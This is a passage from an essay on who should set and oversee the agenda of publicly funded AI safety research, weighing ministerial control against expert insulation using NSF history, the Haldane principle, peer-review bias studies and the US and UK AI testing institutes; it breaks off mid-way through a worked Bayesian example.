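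Congress agreed to a compromise in 1950. Under the new law, the president appointed the director and a 24-member National Science Board with the Senate's consent. The director had a six-year term, but the president could end it early. Scientists kept most of their influence over individual grants because the foundation relied on them to judge proposals. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950), Truman said the law met his objections.

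The dispute hurt science. While it lasted, the Office of Naval Research and the National Institutes of Health took over much of the work that Bush had intended for the foundation. Bush had proposed a first-year budget of $33.5 million, but the foundation's first budget was $225,000, according to the National Science Foundation's *Important Historical Dates*.

Truman's argument is strong against a board that appoints its own director and answers to nobody, but weaker against a guaranteed budget or a right to publish, because a president could still dismiss a director who had both protections. Dismissal helps voters only if they know the reason for it. When Chris Fall resigned as head of the American testing centre in 2026, the Commerce Department gave no explanation, so voters could not tell whether he had failed, quarrelled with somebody or left for a better job.

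### Which harms to study

Even experts who agree on the facts may disagree about what to study. Suppose an institute has £10 million to spend on one of two projects. Research on biological attacks would cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, saving an average of ten lives a year. Research on AI-assisted fraud would save 50,000 people £1,000 each, or £50 million a year. British transport planners value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. At that value, saving ten lives is worth £20 million, so the fraud research looks better.

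But someone who thinks that losing 100,000 people at once is much worse than 100,000 separate deaths could reasonably choose the research on biological attacks. Other projects might reduce discrimination by hiring software or help people who have lost their jobs to AI, and neither benefit has an agreed monetary value. Scientists can estimate the probabilities, but they are not trained to weigh these losses against one another.

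Experts also disagree about the probabilities, which complicates the argument. A minister who cuts research on losing control of AI may fear a catastrophe as much as anyone but think it very unlikely. Specialists' opinions deserve more weight on how likely a catastrophe is than on how much it would matter.

Politicians often combine the two questions in one phrase. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the American centre to study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported. The word "demonstrable" determines how much proof of a danger the government needs before it will pay to study it, although it sounds like a scientific standard. Researchers can look for early signs that people might lose control of an AI system, but they cannot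 demonstrate the disaster in advance. How much proof to require depends partly on how bad it would be to start the research too late, which is a value judgement.

Politicians also disagree about what counts as a harm. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a *Wired* report that officials had told the institute's staff earlier in 2025 to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." The Biden administration had worried more about AI systems that discriminate against minorities. Both administrations could say they opposed bias, but they were asking for different tests.

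Such choices still involve value judgments when officials make them. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Serena Oduro of the research organisation Data & Society describes how work on discrimination lost ground at the American institute while Biden was still president. At the institute's first public workshop, in November 2023, officials proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked for every other group to consider civil society's concerns as well. Instead, the society group became one on safety and security. Oduro advocates for the work that lost out, but her account shows how officials can narrow an agenda without an election or a ministerial announcement. Lutnick's change was at least public, so voters who disliked it knew whom to blame.

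### Polanyi and Kitcher on who should set the agenda

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the classic argument for letting scientists set the research agenda in "The Republic of Science" (1962). He compared research to many people solving a giant jigsaw puzzle together. They work fastest if each watches the others' progress and responds when someone fits a new piece. A manager who told everyone which piece to try next would slow them to the speed of one person. Scientists likewise choose problems by watching what others have just discovered, and specialists in neighbouring fields keep one another's standards high.

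Polanyi also argued that nobody can predict which research will be useful. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about practical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one, though the first atomic bombs were dropped that August.

Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) describes an ideal he calls well-ordered science. Representatives of different groups in society begin with their own preferences about what science should achieve, then revise them after learning from experts what is possible and from one another what each group needs. Experts then estimate how likely each research programme is to produce the results people want. The representatives choose a budget and an agenda, voting if they cannot agree. Research is well ordered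 if its agenda matches the one this process would have produced, whether or not the process took place.

There is some evidence that scientists and the public would choose different research. In 2000, Deborah Tallon, Jiri Chard and Paul Dieppe compared published research on knee arthritis with the research patients wanted. Most of the studies concerned drugs, but fewer than one in ten patients put drug research first. Many wanted more work on knee replacements, or on education and advice. Patients can misjudge which research will succeed, but they knew something about living with the disease that the researchers' choices did not reflect.

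Polanyi's case is strongest for basic alignment research, where nobody knows whether debate between AI systems, interpretability or something else will work, and a minister who picked one would probably be guessing. His case is much weaker for testing. A government that tests whether models can help people make weapons already knows what it wants to find out, and the testers' curiosity is a poor reason to study something else.

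Kitcher's ideal supports public control but gives little support to control by ministers. He rejects decisions by poorly informed majorities as well as decisions by scientists alone. A minister who announces a new priority after a few meetings with companies has not consulted citizens in Kitcher's sense. His ideal also relies on experts to supply reasonable probabilities, which they cannot yet do for the worst AI risks.

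### What Britain's Haldane principle covers

British scientists who want protection from ministers usually appeal to the Haldane principle, named after Lord Haldane, whose 1918 report examined how the government should organise its departments. People often take it to mean that scientists should decide how to spend public research money.

In "The 'Haldane Principle' and Other Invented Traditions in Science Policy" (2009), the historian David Edgerton argued that the report contains no such principle. Haldane expected departments to direct research for their own needs and wanted a separate minister to be responsible for research of general use. According to Edgerton, politicians attached Haldane's name to the idea of scientific independence only in the 1960s. Throughout the twentieth century, departments, especially the military ones, directed a great deal of research. The principle could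 still be a good one, but its supporters cannot rely on a tradition dating from 1918.

In the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, Parliament wrote into law the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. Ministers must "have regard to" this principle when they fund or direct UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder. This is a weak duty, because a minister can consider the principle and still decide against it.

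The legal version therefore protects decisions about who receives the money and leaves ministers free to choose the total and the broad subjects, much like the American settlement of 1950. It does not cover the AI Security Institute's own staff, who work in a government department, so a minister could move them from one problem to another without overruling peer review.

### When politicians correct experts

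Politicians can correct experts only if someone outside the profession notices a mistake and a politician has the power and a motive to act on it. The politician must also be right, which is harder to guarantee.

American medicine provides a good example. In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted a policy of encouraging researchers to include women in clinical trials. Members of Congress doubted that it was working and asked Congress's audit office to check. The auditors reported in 1990 that NIH had been slow to carry it out. After a hearing, NIH set up an office for research on women's health that September, and in 1993 Congress required by law that clinical research include women and minorities. Legislators found a gap that the experts had left open and required them to fill it, but chose no grants and left the design of the trials to scientists.

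Congress used its power very differently in 1996, after the National Rifle Association objected to studies of gun injuries funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It took $2.6 million, the amount the agency had spent on gun research, from the agency's injury prevention budget and directed the money to other work. It also forbade the agency to use its injury funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The wording did not ban research, but officials feared losing more money and largely stopped funding it. Congress next set aside money for gun research in December 2019, when it provided $25 million for the agency to share with NIH. By then Jay Dickey, the Republican congressman for whom the restriction was named, had said publicly that the research should resume.

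Both cases involved legislators who thought experts had the wrong priorities. In the first, they wanted to know more and relied on an audit. In the second, an organised group feared what the studies would find. That suggests politicians should have more freedom to add a research subject than to ban one. The distinction is imperfect, since adding a subject to a fixed budget takes money from other subjects. Requiring ministers to provide new money for a new priority would prevent them from using it to quietly end an old one.

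The corrections to AI research are too recent to judge. Lutnick's 2025 emphasis on demonstrable risks could prove a sensible response to speculation. It could also look like a mistake if the danger that the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute described in November 2026, while calling themselves highly uncertain, proves real. Politicians can change a research agenda quickly but may not learn for years whether they improved it.

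### Being close to the people who decide

Research does little good if no decision-maker reads it, and a well-protected body may be easy to ignore. A White House official made this argument for the plan to move three senior officials from the American centre. According to CNA, the official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could also bring the centre more money.

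Britain is the best evidence for this argument. In November 2026, when Andy Burnham told Parliament about the institute's letter, he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would offer the institute's expertise to other countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions £500 million in the budget for testing advanced AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, though the institute will receive only part of it. Few research bodies with more legal independence could expect such a response to a letter.

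Burnham's statement that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" is about who should govern AI, and it leaves open who should govern research on it. His conduct suggests a distinction, because the institute's directors formed the opinion and he decided what to do about it. A prime minister can make the decision himself and still let researchers tell the public what they think.

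President Trump also relies on an electoral mandate. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with Trump's claim in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If elected leaders should decide, both were entitled to their view. But voters need independent findings to judge between them, and such findings are scarcer in the United States than in the United Kingdom.

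The centre was restricted before it received any increase in funding, which counts against the argument that closeness to politicians helps. Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre in about April 2026. Over the next two months, the White House restricted what the centre could publish, and in November its annual allocation was still $10 million. Closeness may still bring money later.

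It had not brought much influence either. The centre's tests seem to have had little effect on the government's decision to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although the centre had apparently run the tests only days earlier. Transformer described a struggle over the decision among presidential advisers and business leaders. Even when an evaluator has access to decision-makers, its influence depends on whether they want technical advice.

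The administration had a reason for silence. The Hindustan Times reported that the centre was still testing models internally while officials carried out an executive order that gave national security more weight. Some findings about hacking would help attackers, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argued that a government would want to keep a head start on new cyber abilities private. This justifies removing dangerous details, but not withholding the method, the list of models tested or a short statement of how serious the faults were, because the public can learn that a model is unsafe without seeing those details.

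Experts can work closely with politicians and remain independent if the law requires politicians to respond to their advice. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 created an expert committee that publishes advice on emissions targets and reports each year on progress, and the government must answer those reports in Parliament. Ministers set the first six five-year targets at the levels the committee recommended, but the committee has often complained that government policies were too weak to meet them. The duty to reply does not guarantee action, but it prevents ministers from ignoring the advice in private.

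### Voters who never judge a research budget

Hardly anyone is likely to choose a candidate because of the budget for testing AI models, so a minister's control of that budget may give voters no real control over it. In theory, voters can punish somebody for a funding decision, but in practice they never hear about it.

The American elections of November 2026 showed that AI matters to voters, but not what they want researchers to study. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll combined the two subjects, so a person worried about electricity prices and a person worried about losing control of AI would have given the same answer. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres,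 which suggests that many were thinking of the data centres themselves.

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators seldom inspect agencies regularly, as police officers patrol a street. Instead, they wait for "fire alarms", which are complaints from affected groups, journalists and rivals. Voters can then control an agency indirectly, because politicians fear that somebody will make its failures public. In this account, an uninformed journalist or opposition politician is a bigger problem than an uninformed voter.

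Oversight that relies on outside complaints works only if outsiders can see the problems. If a minister controls both the research and the publication of its results, complaints come too late or not at all. People who value democratic control therefore have a strong reason to make publication independent of ministers, even if they want ministers to control everything else.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to another remedy, involving many more citizens directly. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023), he argues that broad participation duplicates what existing institutions already do, takes up a lot of people's time and can create injustices, because not everyone can spare that time. Participants may also overlook moral problems that nobody in the group faces. He also doubts that AI in general involves a claim to the kind of authority over people that would require their consent.

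This last objection is less relevant to tax-funded research, since the state does claim authority over taxpayers. Himmelreich's other objections apply well. A public meeting on each grant would be slow and would mostly attract people with a stake in the result. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, not to free experts from control. For research funding, that would mean better rules for officials and more openness about what they do.

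### Answering to the public without daily control

A government can keep the power to override experts while making any use of that power public. When Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998, the Treasury kept the power to give the Bank instructions in extreme economic circumstances, through an order that the Treasury must put before Parliament. No government has used this power. An AI law could copy this by letting a minister change an institute's agenda or delay a report only through a written direction with published reasons. Such a rule would have required an official to sign the American order to stop publishing, which reached the public through unnamed sources.

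Some reasons involve secrets, which governments routinely put in a classified annex to an unclassified document. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced AI models, in an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). An institute could report its test results the same way.

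Requests that are not legally binding may achieve very little. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Lutnick in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests or produced any documents in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) covers all her requests, so it does not show how many concerned the testing centre. As a member of the minority, she could not compel an answer. Democrats take control of the House in January and will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony.

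The incoming chairs may have other priorities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists subjects they have promised to investigate, including AI companies, chip exports, data centres and surveillance. The testing centre is not one of the main items. If a new majority asks about the missing reports, the first answers will come more than six months after the order to stop publishing them.

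Courts can help people outside Congress get government information, but slowly. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the government's AI testing framework and reached an agreement in September 2026, but the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Requiring the government to publish by a fixed date would help more than a right to request documents, because a government can prolong a dispute over a request for years.

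Audits have the best record of changing research, at least in the case of including women in clinical trials. The auditors had access to the agency's records, their report was public, and legislators were ready to act on it. An AI institute's procedures would be easier to audit than its science. Auditors could check whether it spent money on the subjects in its published plan, and whether anyone outside the institute had altered one of its reports.

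Citizens' panels have had smaller effects. In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held workshops where members of the public discussed possible medical uses of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. Participants preferred technologies that would help people manage their own health and disliked devices that would diagnose and treat an illness without involving the patient. The council used their views to design a funding call that gave those devices lower priority. Scientists still wrote and judged the proposals. This is close to what Kitcher had in mind, but it concerned one modest call, and the council had chosen the subject and the options before consulting the public.

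NICE, which advises Britain's health service on which treatments to pay for, also had a citizens' council. In 2006 most of the council's members wanted NICE to make exceptions for people in immediate danger of death, even when a treatment was very expensive. NICE later declined to adopt this as a separate rule, but people outside NICE could see both the council's advice and NICE's reasons for rejecting it.

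The evidence is even weaker for AI. A small group of ordinary citizens attended public events around Britain's AI summit in November 2023 and made recommendations, but there is no sign that they changed the new institute's programme. A panel would probably have more effect if the institute asked it a question that experts cannot answer alone, such as how to divide next year's money between research on fraud, discrimination and catastrophic risks, and had to publish a reply to its answer.

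## How a protected funder can favour one research community

A research funder can give most of its money to people who think alike while following every rule, so an audit for rule-breaking would not catch it. A young field has few specialists, so the same people review proposals, work for the funding agency and apply for its grants. They agree on which questions matter and what counts as good evidence, and they sincerely give higher ratings to work that shares those assumptions. The groups they fund train students, some of whom later become reviewers. If the agency is insulated, politicians who hear from rejected researchers can do little about it.

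One community's advantage among reviewers can fade if the other community keeps applying. Suppose that communities A and B submit equally good proposals in equal numbers in every round, and that A supplies 60% of the reviewers. The panel funds 22% of A's proposals and 18% of B's, so A wins 55% of the grants. If the agency then picks its next reviewers in proportion to the grants each community won, A supplies 55% of them, and its advantage almost disappears within a few rounds.

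Now suppose that both communities need these grants to survive, so each one's share of the proposals in a round equals its share of the grants in the round before. If A starts with 60% of the reviewers and 60% of the proposals, and the panel's bias grows with A's majority, A's share of the grants rises to 65%, then 71%, 79% and 87%. A weaker bias would slow this drift but not stop it. The favoured community becomes entrenched when researchers who lose out leave the field, which they will do sooner if one funder pays for most of the field's work.

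An in-house institute has no grant panel, but it can drift in the same way through hiring.

### Reviewers who know the work and favour it

The best measurement of this favouritism comes from NIH's grant committees. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased in favour of them.

NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms and have more influence, and temporary members, who attend when needed. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had equal numbers of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), which covered almost 100,000 applications, having one more permanent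 member among the close reviewers raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

To judge that quality, Li needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. NIH expects such complete preliminary results that researchers often publish the work even without the grant, so she matched applications to later papers and counted their citations. Close reviewers were better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

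That is a good reason to let specialists choose between projects within a field, but a poor reason to let them decide how much money the field should get, because citations come largely from people in the same field. If a whole community shares a mistaken assumption, its members will cite each other's mistaken papers, which will then score well on Li's measure. The favouritism also arose at an agency whose budget Congress votes on every year, so ordinary political control did not prevent it.

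Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found the opposite bias. They ran a real grant competition at an American medical school, in which 142 scientists each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, probably because specialists notice more flaws. The closest evaluators scored proposals about 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones.

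The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Li measured whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, and NIH reviewers knew whose proposal they were reading. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a proposal was to the reviewer's own expertise, and hid applicants' names. Reviewers may therefore favour people and groups they know while being hard on ideas they understand well. If so, hiding names in the first round would remove some of the favouritism.

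It would not help unusual ideas. In the same experiment, scores rose with small amounts of novelty but fell for the most novel proposals, by about as much as they fell for closeness. The experiment could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. Even so, a new field such as alignment research, where nobody knows which approach will work, has more to lose from low scores for very novel proposals than a settled field does.

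### Newcomers who stay away

Leading scientists can narrow a field without rejecting anyone. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tracks research topics after the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active, and compares them with similar topics whose leading figures had not died.

The dead scientists' former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers on the topic, while outsiders who had never worked with them published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase had offset the decline. NIH grants also fell for collaborators and rose for outsiders. The extra papers came mostly from researchers new to the topic, drew on different earlier work and were unusually influential. The number of outsiders' papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%.

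Deliberate obstruction does not explain this, since only three of the 452 dead scientists had sat on an NIH review panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders moved mainly into the topics whose dead leaders were most cited, which suggests that they had been reluctant to compete with a dominant figure. The increase also seemed weaker where the dead scientist's collaborators sat on funding panels, although that pattern was not always statistically significant. The economists warn against applying their findings to fields where people collaborate differently, and AI safety research, which relies heavily on a few companies' models, may well be one of them.

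If the finding does carry over, rejection rates will not show the problem, because researchers who expect to be rejected do not apply. A funder could therefore treat every proposal fairly and still favour one school of thought.

### Protection as a way to bind opponents

Politicians can also insulate an agency to entrench their own priorities, as the political scientist Terry Moe argued in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989). Because its opponents will eventually control any agency it creates, a governing party writes detailed rules and gives power to boards or career staff who will be hard to redirect. Opponents who cannot block the agency may demand cumbersome procedures that stop it from working well. In a later essay, "Power and Political Institutions", Moe complained that theorists too often treat institutions as ways to cooperate, when some let one side impose its will on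 the other.

Parties have good reason to fear their successors. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62% of the US agencies created since 1946 had been terminated by 1997, and that termination was more likely when an agency's opponents gained power. Appointees seem to act on this fear. Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic Subdelegation*, found that appointees give more authority to civil servants who share their views, particularly in the last months before the other party takes over.

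A party's interest in insulation depends on its chances at the next election. Suppose that an institute is worth 10 units a year to a party while its own ministers run it, and nothing while its opponents do. Insulation lowers the institute's value to 8 when the party governs, because its ministers lose some control, and raises it to 6 when the party is out of office. For a party with a 50% chance of governing, insulation raises the average value from 5 to 7, but for a party with a 90% chance, it lowers the average from 9 to 7.8. In this example, a party would offer insulation only if its chance of holding office were below 75%.

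Voters should therefore be wary of a government that makes a research funder independent just before losing power. If Republicans passed a charter for the American testing centre in their last weeks in control of Congress, Democrats would have reason to check whether it protected research in general or only the centre's 2025 mission. A charter that guaranteed funding and publication but did not fix the research subjects would bind opponents much less, and support from both parties would make it less suspect.

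### The House committee's letter of December 2023

On 14 December 2023, when the US AI Safety Institute was six weeks old, senior members of Congress challenged how it planned to spend its research money. Frank Lucas, the Republican chair of the House science committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, wrote to Laurie Locascio, who ran NIST, the institute's parent agency. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists four more signatories, all leaders of the committee's panels, two from each party. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that the signatories wanted details of the institute's funding methods and oversight.

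Politico's story on the letter, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified RAND, a large non-profit that advises governments, as the planned partner. NIST officials had told committee staff on 2 November that they planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, but had not announced a competition for them. Earlier that year, RAND had received more than $15 million for work on AI and biological risks from Open Philanthropy, a major funder with roots in effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many prioritise preventing an AI catastrophe.

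The legislators also criticised the field itself, writing that its findings were often self-referential and had not been improved by outside experts' criticism, and that some organisations "hide behind secrecy". In a footnote, they gave a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. RAND replied that the committee had misrepresented the study, which had gone through RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process.

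This episode is not a clear argument for political control, because NIST was fully exposed to politicians. Its officials described the planned grants to the committee three days after President Biden signed the executive order that called for much of the work. Officials hurrying to satisfy a president are likely to choose partners they already know.

Congress did notice, however, because NIST depends on it for money and had to brief congressional staff. The legislators asked for a fair process and did not say who should win. Nor were they trying to close the institute. In February 2024 three of the six signatories, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a request for an extra $10 million to set it up (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). An institute with its own income might never have briefed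 the committee. A law could keep this check by requiring an insulated funder to tell legislators in advance how it will choose recipients, while leaving the choice to the funder.

The complaint about quality is harder to judge. Many AI safety researchers publish preprints, blog posts and company reports because models change faster than journals can review papers. Other AI researchers also rely heavily on preprints, and some secrecy protects the public from dangerous details. But outsiders cannot easily check work that lacks both independent review and published data, and a funder that uses insiders to assess such work has little evidence to check their opinions against.

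### Where the field's money comes from

In December 2024 Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Todd's charity has received money from Good Ventures, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the field's dependence on it. His estimate excludes government funding and AI companies' own research. Good Ventures gave mainly through Open Philanthropy, which spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to a funding overview by Stephen McAleese.

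More donors have appeared since then. In October 2025 ten foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years through a programme called Humanity AI, whose focus is closer to the concerns of people who study AI's effects on work and democracy. That month the OpenAI Foundation said it would commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it tried to work with more donors.

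These announcements do not show that the largest funder's share of AI safety grants has fallen, because they include money for other subjects and promised money can take years to reach researchers. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from an AI company, so its money makes the field more dependent on the industry while reducing its reliance on one couple.

Governments could do more to change this. The British institute's 2026 budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million was nearly twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. A government that recruited its reviewers from the foundation's grantees would reinforce the foundation's judgements. If it recruited them elsewhere, researchers the foundation had turned down could apply to a second funder with different opinions, which would keep B in the field in the example of A and B.

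### Safety research and ethics research

Researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination by hiring software, often call their field AI ethics. Many of them think that the people who study catastrophic risks from AI have taken over the word "safety" and the funding that goes with it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, made a moderate version of this complaint in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023). They argued that technical fixes to models are not enough, because harm also depends on the institutions that build and use them, and that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks and harms count. This supports mixed panels as much as ministerial control, since a minister advised only by technologists would have the same blind spots.

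In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction merged into one community. Its members recruit people and produce knowledge through online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions, and the recruitment and knowledge production reinforce each other. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations.

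Ahmed and her co-authors show how shared assumptions can spread, but not that the assumptions are wrong. Most disciplines recruit students and give prizes too. Their account does affect how much weight expert agreement deserves. When the directors of Britain's institute warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of AI, they led a body that had hired some senior staff from the organisations where this concern developed. Their warning deserves attention because they test the models, but it is weaker as independent confirmation that the community was right.

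Hiring caused a dispute in the United States as well. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the American institute because of his links to effective altruism. The Commerce Secretary made him its head of AI safety the following month. Christiano had helped develop the standard method for training chatbots with human feedback and co-written the original proposal for debate between AI systems. The institute faced much the same trade-off that Li found at NIH, since the people who know most about a subject often have strong opinions on what matters in it.

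"AI safety for everyone" (2025) suggests that the field extends well beyond the community that Ahmed and her colleagues describe. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed almost 400 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of practical work on current systems, such as making models harder to trick and easier to interpret. They warned that equating safety with preventing human extinction could drive away researchers who do this work. A government could therefore find reviewers well outside that community. But much of the community's work appears on forums and in preprints, so a review of mainly peer-reviewed papers would miss some of the work that critics find narrow.

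"Mind the Gap!" (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. Some separation is normal, since studying software attacks and studying discrimination take different skills. The reliance on so few connecting papers is more worrying for a funder, because the researchers best placed to judge both kinds of work would quickly become overloaded.

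### Political control narrows agendas too

Elected politicians do not reliably protect the research that a small expert community leaves out. Britain's ministers dropped bias from their institute's work in 2025, though this was the subject that critics of the safety community most wanted the institute to keep. A minister with the power to rescue a neglected subject can also abandon it. Li's findings support this, since politicians cannot learn from an annual budget vote which reviewer favoured which colleague.

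AI companies may also find it easier to influence a body that politicians control. They can lobby ministers, offer investment and threaten to move jobs abroad, while a university group that studies discrimination has little to offer them or threaten them with. The American dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models gives this argument some support, because business leaders took part in the White House's discussions. But one dispute is not much evidence, and those business leaders did not all want the same outcome.

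Insulation would remove only some of industry's influence. An institute that ministers cannot instruct could still soften a report to keep its early access to a company's models, or because its staff hope to work there later. Legislators worried about this would have to add other rules, such as a waiting period before senior staff can join a company they have tested, or a legal duty on companies to share models. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a duty to share models might mean that an American institute's leaders lose their protection from dismissal.

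### Keeping a protected funder open

Rotating reviewers, the most familiar safeguard, does little by itself. The permanent members of NIH's review panels already served limited terms when Li measured their bias. Rotation helps only if the new reviewers come from other research communities, so an AI safety funder would need people from computer security, statistics, medicine, law and the social sciences as well as from the safety community.

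In the example of A and B, requiring each community to supply half the reviewers would stop the drift at once but not reverse it. If A already had 87% of the grants and proposals, it would keep that share, so the rule should be in place from the start. Outside reviewers also make more mistakes. Boudreau and colleagues found signs that experts ranked the best proposals more meaningfully than larger groups of less expert evaluators did. A funder could let specialists judge whether a project will work and the mixed panel judge whether it is worth doing.

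Open calls would address the House committee's main complaint, but they do not attract people who expect to lose. Some funders have tried a lottery among applications that pass a basic quality check, which the American Economic Association also mentions as a way to avoid insiders' bias. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, introduced one for its small grants in 2022. It later reported more applications from scholars of minority ethnic backgrounds and from institutions it had rarely funded. Applicants who believe the draw is fair have more reason to apply. A lottery suits many small grants better than a few large ones, because a large project that barely passed the check could use up much of the budget.

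Reserving money for dissenting work most directly addresses how bias becomes entrenched, because it keeps the losing community in the field. The US National Science Foundation's experience suggests that the reservation must be compulsory. From 1990 to 2006, its staff could spend up to 5% of their budgets on small exploratory grants without outside review. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander's 2013 evaluation found that the grants had produced some highly successful research, but that staff had spent only about 0.6% of the agency's operating budget on them.

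Somebody must still decide what counts as dissent. The usual panel may choose mild disagreement from people it already respects, while ministers can use the money to support doubts that suit them or their industrial allies. Under a simpler rule, the reserved money would go to the proposals on which reviewers disagreed most, provided at least one rated them very highly. Reviewers disagree often enough that there would be enough candidates. This rule would still miss ideas that every reviewer dislikes, so an outside panel might control part of the money.

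Legislators can also require the funder's governing board to represent a broad range of groups. The law that created PCORI, the American medical research funder with its own trust fund, reserves board seats for patients, doctors and other health-care providers, insurers, manufacturers and government. Patients also help review its research proposals. An AI safety equivalent might reserve seats for security experts, consumer groups, trade unions and civil-rights organisations as well as AI researchers. Each group would then defend its seat, and Moe would expect the party that wrote the law to give most of the seats to its allies. That would be harder if different institutions filled the seats, and a review of the list on a fixed date would let a later legislature add groups the original law left out.

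## Whether political swings test how broad the support is

Critics of insulation also argue that it removes a useful test of how broad a programme's support is. Elections bring in governments that dislike much of what their predecessors did. If a programme survives several of them, people with very different politics must have found it worth keeping, whereas one that the first hostile government closes may only ever have had one side's support. Once a legislature guarantees a programme's future, its survival no longer shows whether it has broad support or is merely hard to close.

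American public broadcasting fits this argument well. In March 2025, four months before Congress rescinded the funding, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the federal government should keep funding NPR and PBS. Overall, 43% said yes and 24% said no. Democrats favoured continued funding by 69% to 5%, while Republicans favoured ending it by 44% to 19%. Advance funding had kept the money coming for decades while support split along party lines.

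Whether AI safety research is a similar case depends on how much a cut reveals about support.

### A cut as a test result

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that support for a programme is broad, meaning that most people in both main parties want it, and a 40% chance that it is narrow. A hostile government takes office. It would cut a broadly supported programme with probability 0.3 and a narrowly supported one with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the chance that support is broad after a cut:

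P(broad | cut) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

If the programme survives, the chance rises:

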